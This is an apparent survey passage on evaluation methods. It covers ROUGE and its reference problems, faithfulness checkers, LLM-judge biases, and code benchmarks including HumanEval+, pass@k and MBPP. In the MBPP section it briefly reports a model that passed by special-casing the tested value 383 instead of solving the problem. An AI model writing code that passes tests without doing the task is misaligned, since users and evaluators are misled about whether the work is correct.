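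Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) is a systematic review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores, and differences in method were common enough to make many published comparisons unreliable. Grusky also found that thousands of papers had used unofficial versions of ROUGE with bugs that produce wrong scores. Few papers cite the software they used, so it is nearly impossible to tell which published scores are correct.

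This problem is worse than the one with BLEU settings. Post could show how much tokenisation changed a BLEU score and offer a standard program to fix it, but a reader who finds a faulty ROUGE package often can't tell which papers used it.

### Paying for better summaries

If the highlights are poor references, researchers can pay people to write better ones. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid six freelance writers $4 per article to summarise 100 news articles in about 50 words each. Half the articles came from CNN/DailyMail and half from XSUM, a BBC dataset that uses each article's bold opening as the reference. Crowd workers rated these summaries, the original references and summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model that was among the best at the time.

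| Summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The writers' and the model's summaries received similar ratings, and the original references were rated far lower. Crowd ratings alone would be weak evidence, because SummEval's crowd workers agreed little with its experts, but those experts also gave the CNN/DailyMail references low marks.

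The team then had six people compare the writers' and the model's summaries in pairs. Overall they liked the two equally, but their agreement on which summary was better had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, barely above chance. Each rater had a fairly steady preference, but these cancelled out because the raters wanted different things from a summary. One rater, who had written heavily paraphrased summaries for the study, chose the model's 57% of the time, although the model copied much longer passages from the articles. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* that low agreement is a common weakness of human evaluations of summaries.

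The new summaries also made ROUGE work better. On XSUM, ROUGE-L scores against the original references correlated negatively with faithfulness (−0.27), so systems that stuck to the facts tended to score lower. When Zhang and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation became clearly positive. They call this an initial study, but it fits their other results, in which the metrics agreed best with people on the qualities on which the references were good.

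### Changing the reference

Good references can still disagree, as the two bridge summaries do. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, measured how much this affects rankings. They took the 100 SummEval articles, each with ten extra references written by crowd workers, and added four large language models to SummEval's 16 systems. They then drew one reference per article at random, ranked the systems by ROUGE, and repeated this 100 times.

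Two such rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.62 for ROUGE-L. Two researchers using ROUGE-1 with different but equally reasonable references would therefore disagree about the order of roughly one pair of systems in four. In the worst case the correlation was slightly negative. BERTScore reached 0.79, and ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be as stable. A stable metric could still give the same wrong ranking every time.

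The study also scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights as if a system had written them, using the ten crowd-written summaries as references. The highlights scored lower than every system on overlap metrics in all but one case.

To test how well ROUGE evaluates newer models, Casola and colleagues had three master's students in computational linguistics rate summaries of 48 documents of 12 kinds, including many that aren't news. For each document, the students also picked the best and worst of nine summaries, four by language models and five by people.

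| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Picked as best | Picked as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 45.0 | 18.7 | 34.5 | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 44.0 | 19.2 | 34.2 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) | 43.5 | 20.0 | 35.3 | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 19.1 | 34.2 | 11% | 12% |

GPT-4o scores highest on ROUGE-1, but Llama scores highest on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, even though it is the smallest of the four models and the one the students most often called the worst. Claude scores lowest on ROUGE-2. Forty-eight documents and three raters are too few to determine which model is best, but there is no sign that ROUGE can determine it either. On single summaries, the correlation between the metrics and the students' ratings was weak or absent. Adding references had strengthened the correlation for older systems, but it didn't for these models. The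 students also tended to rate the models' summaries above the human ones, so it is odd to score a model by how closely its summary resembles a human one.

### Languages other than English

Nearly all this evidence comes from English. ROUGE treats two forms of a word as different words unless the scoring program strips their endings. This matters more in a language like Russian, where "book" can be *kniga*, *knigu* or *knigi* depending on its role in the sentence. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the score depends on which program divides the text into words.

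*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared metrics with human judgements in eight languages. Overlap metrics agreed with people less well in fusional languages, where one ending can express several things, such as case and number. For some of these languages the correlation was negative until the researchers changed how they split the text into tokens. Overlap metrics did better in agglutinative languages, which build words from chains of separate endings. Agglutinative languages also have many word forms, so the number of forms can't fully explain the weaker results in fusional languages.

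The translation metric COMET beat the other neural metrics in the study and agreed with human judgments better than overlap metrics did in languages with little data. This is surprising given its poor results in WMT's 2025 contest, and it shows that a metric's rank in one test may not carry over to another.

In *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, Forde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot in which people compared summaries head to head in English, Chinese and Indonesian. They tested ROUGE, BERTScore and LLM judges, and found the standard metrics unreliable in English and worse in the other two languages. Neural metrics are therefore not guaranteed to work better than ROUGE, and researchers need to check whichever metric they choose against human ratings in the language they are studying.

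### Why researchers still use ROUGE

ROUGE is still widely used despite these drawbacks. Casola and colleagues reviewed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE, followed by BERTScore at 44%. ROUGE is simple, takes very little compute, and is easy to adapt to a new language.

BLEU has these advantages too, but translation researchers have done far more to replace it than summarisation researchers have done to replace ROUGE. Reiter, in *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, attributes the difference to publishing habits. Summarisation researchers had told him it was almost impossible to publish a new model with poor ROUGE scores, even if human evaluations showed it worked well. He cites a finding that every paper introducing a summarisation model at the main language processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else. Newcomers learn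 from those papers. One of his students showed him summaries full of invented facts and had trouble seeing the problem, because their ROUGE scores were good.

If this is right, more evidence against ROUGE won't be enough to change practice, because a researcher who drops it still has to get past reviewers who expect it. The explanation rests on what colleagues told Reiter, not on a study of reviews, but it would explain why researchers keep using ROUGE even though other metrics are also easy to compute, which convenience alone doesn't. One of those metrics is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. In a test on medical notes, doctors corrected computer-written summaries of their consultations, and the researchers, one of them Reiter's doctoral student, timed the corrections. Edit distance predicted the time better than any of seven versions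 of ROUGE, but its correlation was only 0.55, and Reiter wants at least 0.7 before he trusts a metric.

Overlap metrics are useful under some conditions. In Zhang's study, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.72 with relevance on CNN/DailyMail, and when language models were compared only with each other, people usually preferred the higher-scoring one if the gap was more than 5 points. ROUGE-L was less reliable for comparing different kinds of system, because it favoured older models trained on the CNN/DailyMail highlights.

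A strict format also helps keep ROUGE rankings stable. For the DUC 2004 dataset, people wrote reference summaries of at most 75 characters, about the length of a headline. When Casola and colleagues swapped these references, the ROUGE-1 rankings hardly changed, although they ranked only four models. For longer summaries, averaging over several references makes ROUGE steadier than taking the best match.

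ROUGE can seldom distinguish between current models. On the 100 SummEval articles, with all the references available, the four language models' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 35.9 to 37.5. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored highest and GPT-4o lowest.

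## Summarisation: checking facts and judging with LLMs

ROUGE compares a summary only with a reference, so it can't detect a statement that the article doesn't support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination and a summary without any hallucinations faithful. Faithfulness is not the same as truth. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that called water odourless would be correct but unfaithful.

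### Invented content in XSum

Much of the early evidence comes from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as the reference summary, and the summariser gets only the rest of the article.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020) had three trained annotators check five summaries of each of 500 articles. One was the BBC's reference, and four neural systems wrote the others. The annotators highlighted every passage that the article didn't support. They labelled a passage intrinsic if it garbled information from the article, as when a system called the mayoral candidate Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, and extrinsic if it added information that wasn't there. The table shows the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked the same word.

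| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| See's copying network | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer that starts from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The references contain about as much unsupported content as the systems' summaries, but probably for a different reason. Journalists know things that the article leaves out, such as the year of an election. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the references were true, and had annotators check the systems' hallucinations against Wikipedia and Google. Even for the BERT-based system, which did best, only about a tenth of the summaries with hallucinations were true.

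Current models are much better than these four, so the percentages are out of date. The result for the references still matters, because a system trained on XSum learns to add things the article doesn't contain.

The bridge example from the discussion of ROUGE shows why the metric misses such errors. The reference was "the council will close the bridge for repairs". The false summary "the council will close the bridge for good" gets 0.88 on ROUGE-1 and 0.86 on ROUGE-2. The correct summary "the council will shut the bridge for repairs" gets 0.88 and 0.71. A false word lowers the score no more than a synonym does, and here it lowers ROUGE-2 less.

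In one of Maynez's examples, the article reports that Zac Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. See's network wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1. An accurate summary scored 66.7, so ROUGE ranked the two correctly, but a reader couldn't tell from a score of 45.7 that the name, the party and the result were all wrong. The reference summary also mentioned 2016, which wasn't in the article, so a system that added the year gained a matching word.

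### Checking a summary against its article

Researchers can check a summary against its article with an entailment model. The model takes the article as a premise and the summary as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. In Maynez's study, the entailment probability had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-L and 0.19 for BERTScore.

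A correlation of 0.43 is still modest. Most entailment models are trained on pairs of single sentences, and articles are much longer. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that these models transferred poorly in an earlier attempt to use them on summaries.

FactCC and SummaC are two attempts to fix this. FactCC is a classifier trained on sentences that a program has altered, for example by swapping a name or inserting a "not". But Goyal and Durrett (2021) found in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that simple artificial errors differ from those that systems make on XSum. They got better results by training on errors that people had marked in detail.

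SummaC splits both texts into sentences. In its simplest version, it finds the article sentence that best supports each of the n summary sentences, then averages:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(article sentence i entails summary sentence j)

If a summary's three sentences have best probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the summary scores 0.65, although one sentence is almost certainly unsupported. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two parts of the article may also score badly, because no single article sentence entails it.

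In question-answering checks such as QAGS, one model writes questions about the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score measures how well the answers match. If the ferry will run until July according to the summary but until June according to the article, a question such as "Until when will the ferry run?" would get two different answers, so the check would catch the error.

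The weak point of this check is its questions, which can miss the error. In Maynez's test, a system wrote that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed, and annotators marked part of the summary as a hallucination. The question was "What type of mine has collapsed?" The answer was "coal" in both the source and the summary, so the summary passed. This version of the check had a correlation of only 0.04 with the annotators' judgements.

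Both kinds of check are also easy to game by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. When Maynez and colleagues picked whichever of the four systems' summaries had the highest entailment probability, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9%, for the best single system, to 31.5%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They recommend using entailment together with a reference-based metric.

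### Old errors and new ones

By 2022 there were many checkers, and most papers reported a new best score. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combines nine sets of human labels into a benchmark called AggreFact and groups the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. See's network is in the oldest group, and BART, Pegasus and T5 are in the newest.

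The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | CNN/DailyMail, oldest systems | CNN/DailyMail, early transformers | CNN/DailyMail, newest systems | XSum, newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (questions) | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC, simple version | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 56.1 |
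| SummaC, trained version | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| DAE (entailment within sentences) | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 62.6 |

A different checker scores best in each column. DAE's lead on XSum may come partly from its training data, which included Maynez's annotations. On CNN/DailyMail, the checkers' accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for summaries from the newest systems than for those from the oldest. The oldest systems also produced 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so a checker could top the overall ranking mostly by catching obvious faults, such as repetition, in systems that few people still used.

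Most checkers return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off below which a summary counts as unfaithful. The trained SummaC scored 70.3 on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries when Tang and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each dataset, and 61.0 with a single cut-off for all of them. A user with a new kind of document has no labels for choosing the cut-off, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

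FaithBench tests fact checkers on summaries written by ten large language models. Bao and colleagues kept the passages on which five popular checkers disagreed most, and had specialists annotate 660 summaries. The best of twelve checkers, GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. When checkers disagree, at least one is wrong, so this selection guaranteed poor results for some of them, and the scores don't show how well checkers do on ordinary summaries.

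The summarisers' rankings also depended on what counted as a hallucination. Annotators marked clear, unwanted hallucinations in 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, the fourth-lowest share among the ten summarisers. When Bao and colleagues also counted doubtful cases and additions that readers might welcome, the share rose to 84% and Claude tied for seventh.

LLM judges can do much better when their prompts include annotated examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested judges on FaithBench with prompts that included hallucinations annotated by people. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, up from 56.3% with a simple prompt, and o3-mini reached 84.0%. The small Llama 3.1 model reached only 60.8%. People may have to annotate new examples for each kind of text, which would reduce the savings from using a judge.

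Some tests still use old summaries. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual learning for frontier models, includes a test on 1,250 XSum summaries with Maynez's labels. A high score on this test mainly shows that a model can spot the mistakes of 2020 systems.

### One label for a whole summary

Most of these benchmarks have one label per summary. By the usual definition, a single false sentence makes the summary unfaithful, but annotators may not apply this rule strictly. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this by having five open language models label every sentence in four benchmarks, then taking the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels. If faithful sentences score 1 and false ones 0, a summary with two faithful sentences and one false one has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators followed the rule, their labels should agree better with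 the minimum than with the mean.

On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean sentence score than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because wrongly flagging one sentence distorts the minimum more than the mean. So an annotator reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and found that 61 were unfaithful.

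The problem varies a lot between benchmarks. In LLM-AggreFact, a later collection of such labels, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% of the supposedly faithful summaries in the CNN/DailyMail part and in 40% of those in the rest. Some of the errors in another benchmark, HaluEval, were stray website text from the CNN/DailyMail highlights, so they reflect problems with the references more than with how people rate.

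Which checker scores best depends on these labels. If annotators let one false sentence pass, a lenient checker that averages over sentences, as the simple version of SummaC does, can agree with them more often than a strict one that catches the error.

### G-Eval

An LLM judge can rate a summary's coherence or relevance as well as its faithfulness. The best-known method for summaries is G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). The prompt describes the task and defines one quality to be scored from 1 to 5. The model then writes evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary covers them. The researchers add these steps, the article and the summary to the prompt, and the model fills in a form with a score.

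Like the translation judges, G-Eval would produce many ties if it used the model's whole-number answers. It therefore weights each possible score sᵢ by the probability that the model gives it:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

GPT-4's output probabilities weren't available, so the researchers estimated them by running each prompt 20 times and counting the answers. If GPT-4 answers 2 twice, 3 twelve times and 4 six times, the final score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2.

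They compared the scores with the human ratings in SummEval, summary by summary. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Metric | Consistency with the article | Average of four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| BERTScore | 0.110 | 0.225 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.386 | 0.401 |
| UniEval (smaller trained model) | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.507 | 0.514 |

GPT-4 did far better than ROUGE-L but only slightly better than UniEval. The evaluation steps and weighting added little. The average was 0.500 without the steps and 0.502 without the weighting, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model. SummEval's summaries also come from older systems, whose faults are easier to spot.

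G-Eval's advantage was larger for faithfulness on XSum. On a set of XSum summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 with human labels, compared with 0.30 for FactCC, 0.18 for QAGS and 0.02 for ROUGE-L.

An LLM judge can still miss obvious errors. In a worked example that OpenAI published for developers, ROUGE-1 scored a clumsy summary, with phrases like "avoiding harmful stuff", above a better one. A GPT-4 judge preferred the better summary, but gave it full marks for fluency even though it begins "OpenAI aims to AGI benefits all humanity".

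### Self-preference, length and order

Liu, Iter and colleagues suspected that their judge might favour text written by language models. They had it score the news summaries by freelance writers and GPT-3.5 from the earlier comparison. The judge gave GPT-3.5 higher average scores even where people preferred the freelancer's version. This is only weak evidence of bias, because the gap was under a quarter of a point on the five-point scale and people had barely agreed on which summaries were better.

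Later work provides firmer evidence because it uses answers that a program can check. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria such as "no commas". They counted how often a judge passed an answer on criteria it had actually failed, and divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

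On coding problems, eight of twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On instructions like the one about commas, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were statistically significant. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. The researchers had no correct answers for HealthBench, so they used the majority vote of five judges instead. On the instruction-following test, taking a majority vote reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

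Hiding the models' names doesn't help much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8% rather than increasing it. Seven of eight judges still favoured their own answers when the researchers removed the rubric. Neither study used summaries, so the size of the effect may be different there.

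Judges can also favour longer answers, although a longer answer may simply be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing answers padded with filler and answers with content cut out. On the padding test, zero means no preference and a positive score means that the judge prefers the padded version. Three judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for answers without filler. All four usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so even the judges with a length bias could recognise missing content.

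The order in which an LLM judge sees two texts can change its verdict. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. Random inconsistency alone can't explain this rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses its verdict with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma, one of the judges, chose the first answer about 88% of the time, which would give a reversal rate of 79%. Llama and Qwen had reversal rates below 50%, so their reversals could be noise.

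The size of the bias depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also found systematic order effects when LLM judges compared pairs of SummEval summaries.

Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge, but they can run every comparison in both orders. Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers summary A are 1.2 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average, 0.8, is the judge's real preference for A, and half the difference, 0.4, is the advantage of coming first. Zhang, Meng and colleagues build their method on this calculation. It assumes that order is the judge's only bias, and it doesn't correct for self-preference or length bias.

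### Hotel highlights

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study from the travel company trivago and Charles University in Prague, seems to contradict G-Eval. It evaluated hotel highlights, which are one-sentence selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description. About 20 people judged each of 120 highlights, and the researchers compared each metric's scores with the share of people who found an error.

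Counting how many of the highlight's words also occur in the description gave a correlation of 0.63. A recent entailment model reached 0.67, but an older one reached only 0.08. BLEU and BERTScore, also computed against the description, reached 0.51 and 0.57.

In a second test, crowd workers and language models marked errors in 496 highlights. Two groups of workers marked 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556 and Gemma 3 marked 178. o3-mini marked very few, but most of those were right. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

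These results conflict with G-Eval less than they appear to. Schmidtová and colleagues never ran the language models on the 120 highlights, so there is no correlation for those models to compare with the 0.63. Finding the exact wrong words is also harder than scoring a whole summary. Word overlap did well partly because it compared highlights with the source instead of a reference. A highlight that reuses the description's words is usually faithful, just as copied passages predicted consistency in SummEval. Word overlap would probably do much worse on XSum, where a good summary needs new wording.

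The human annotations are also poor. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, while Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed the one the researchers gave them. When company experts reviewed 60 of the errors the workers had marked, they found that 32 weren't errors. On shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the workers about as well as the two groups of workers agreed with each other (F1 of 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.28). Even the workers marked too many errors, so GPT-4o still marked far too many, but the study can't show precisely how good the models are.

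### Splitting summaries into facts

Annotators do better with a narrower question. In FaithBench, first-round agreement was sometimes zero, even among specialists. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 on clear cases but 0.58 when doubtful cases had their own category. *FEQA* (2020) also found lower agreement on faithfulness for XSum than for summaries that copy more from the source text.

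To make the question as narrow as possible, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues split each reference summary in their RoSE benchmark into small facts, and crowd workers decide whether a system's summary contains each one. The score is the share of facts present. The bridge reference contains two facts, that the council will close the bridge and that the closure is for repairs. The summary "The council will shut the bridge" contains only the first, so it scores 0.5. An optional penalty lowers the score of summaries longer than the reference.

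Alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. When workers from the same pool gave ordinary 1-to-5 ratings, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35.

Some workers rated summaries without seeing the article, and the systems' average scores correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary ratings from workers who had read it. Both sets of ratings also correlated strongly with summary length (0.83 and 0.88). People seem to prefer longer summaries whatever the article contains, so this preference isn't unique to LLM judges.

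RoSE's annotators agree, but their scores depend on the reference. Workers who had read the article rated GPT-3's summaries the best of four systems', yet those summaries contained the smallest share of the reference's facts (27%, against the highest share of 43%). On CNN/DailyMail, where the references are poor, the workers' ratings may be the better guide to quality.

The choice of human score also changes which metric looks best. On RoSE's CNN/DailyMail summaries, ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.47 with the fact-based scores of individual summaries, while G-Eval with GPT-4 had 0.27. ROUGE and RoSE both reward overlap with the reference, so this doesn't overturn the SummEval result. RoSE's result is more useful to developers who want summaries to contain particular facts, and SummEval's to those who want readers to like them.

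Even careful annotation needs many summaries to detect small differences between systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimate that, for two systems 1 to 2 ROUGE-1 points apart, rating 100 articles would reveal a significant difference only about 20% of the time, and rating 500 would do so about 50% of the time. Most human evaluations at the time used 50 to 100 articles.

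## Code generation: HumanEval and its unit tests

A computer can check a program by running it, but until about 2021 researchers usually scored generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, often using BLEU.

Text overlap works even worse for code than for sentences. Suppose a function should add up the positive numbers in a list, and the reference solution is `return sum(x for x in nums if x > 0)`. If each word and symbol counts as a token, BLEU gives these scores:

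| Program | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| `return sum(x for x in nums if x < 0)` | No, it adds up the negative numbers | 79 |
| `return sum(n for n in nums if n > 0)` | Yes | 0 |

The wrong program differs from the reference by one symbol. The correct program only renames a variable, but it shares no run of four tokens with the reference. Smoothing raises the correct program's score to 27.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in real output in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, write many solutions to each problem in a set, and compared the BLEU scores of the correct and incorrect solutions. The scores overlapped so much that they concluded a better BLEU score might not mean more correct programs. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, also found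 little correlation between BLEU and the share of programs that worked.

### HumanEval and MBPP

Chen and colleagues released their 164 Python problems as HumanEval, which became the standard benchmark for code generation. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, usually with examples, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must return the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from 0, so that 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. Hidden tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then check the function. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had learned from code shared on GitHub, which already included solutions to many published problems.

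MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which Austin and colleagues at Google released the same year, has 974 problems. Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote them, with three tests for each. In the original set-up, the prompt includes all three tests, which occasionally let a model pass without solving the problem. One problem was to check whether a number is a Woodall number, one of the series 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a program that returned true for 383 and false for everything else.

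Some MBPP questions were also unclear, such as "count the number of squares in a rectangle", so Austin and colleagues checked and edited 426 of the problems. They tested their largest model on both versions of 100 problems. It solved 63% before editing and 79% after, so much of its apparent weakness was due to the questions and tests.

### Pass@k and its margin of error

A model can give a different program each time it answers, so researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, they generate n programs for a problem and count the number c that pass:

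pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs are wrong. With 10 programs, 3 of them correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Estimating pass@5 as 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but this method gives results that are too low on average.

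Pass@k for a large k makes a model look more useful than it is. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on pass@1 and 70.2% on pass@100, but a programmer who asks for 100 programs has no hidden tests to show which one works. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts was correct on 77.5%. When they kept only the attempt with the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%.

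HumanEval is also small. If a model solves 90% of 164 problems, the 95% confidence interval is about

± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) ≈ ± 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points either way. This treats the 164 problems as a random sample of similar ones. Each problem is worth 0.6 points, so a one-point lead means one or two more problems solved. Researchers can compare two models somewhat more precisely by looking at the problems that only one of them solved, but they need to use the same problems. *AlgoSkill* (2026) reports 94.67% for a new method on 50 HumanEval problems and 90.85% for ordinary prompting on the full set. The interval for 50 problems is about ±6 points, so the comparison says very little about which method is better.

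### Wrong programs that pass

Problem 58 in HumanEval is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function found the common elements and sorted them correctly, then returned them as a Python set, which removes duplicates but doesn't keep its elements in order.

One of the original tests uses the lists 4, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, 4. The common elements are 2, 3 and 4, and the function passes because of how Python stores small whole numbers. It puts each one in a numbered slot, chosen here by the remainder after division by 8, and reads the slots in order, so 2, 3 and 4 come out sorted. But if both lists are 6, 8, 1, the number 8 goes in slot 0 and comes out first. The function then returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8, an error that none of the original tests caught.

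Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found this error with EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs and asks it for difficult new ones, about 30 per problem. A program then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to create about 1,000 more. For 83 of the problems, the researchers wrote rules that exclude invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one. EvalPlus then runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares the results.

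The new version, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original. Scores fell for nearly every one of the 26 models tested. These are the results when each model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
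| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |

Liu, Xia and colleagues emphasise that two open models, WizardCoder and Phind, overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+. The evidence for WizardCoder is weak, since it solved only two more problems than ChatGPT. When the researchers sampled many answers instead, WizardCoder's pass@1 was 54.5%, behind ChatGPT's 62.5%, while Phind stayed ahead with 67.0%. The drop in scores is much better established than the new ranking of the models.

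The researchers also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%). Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid, and a missing pair of brackets made the reference solution reject every date on the 31st of a month. The original tests didn't include such a date, so they didn't expose the error.

### Which tests to add

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. High coverage does not prove that a program is correct. ChatGPT's function for problem 58 runs the same steps for any two lists, so a single test can cover all of it and still miss the error.

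Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how much coverage helps by choosing small sets of tests from HumanEval+ in several ways, always keeping the original tests. The table shows GPT-4's score on each set.

| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Added to match the branch coverage of HumanEval+ | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Added to catch bugs deliberately put into the reference | 11.4 | 82.9% |
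| Added to catch wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three methods together | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The average of 9.6 tests per problem is higher than Chen's 7.7 because it includes over 100 random checks on each of four problems. Tests chosen for coverage account for only 2.4 of the 12.2 points that GPT-4 lost. Most of the drop comes from tests that had caught other models' mistakes, although there are only about four of these per problem. The choice of tests therefore matters much more than the number, and models seem to make many of the same mistakes.

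Austin and colleagues had found a similar problem in MBPP. One question asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. In all three tests, the letter occurs at most twice, so a function that removes every occurrence passes. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. Their model solved 33 of these under the original tests and 29 once the harder tests were added, so roughly 12% of its apparent solutions were wrong.

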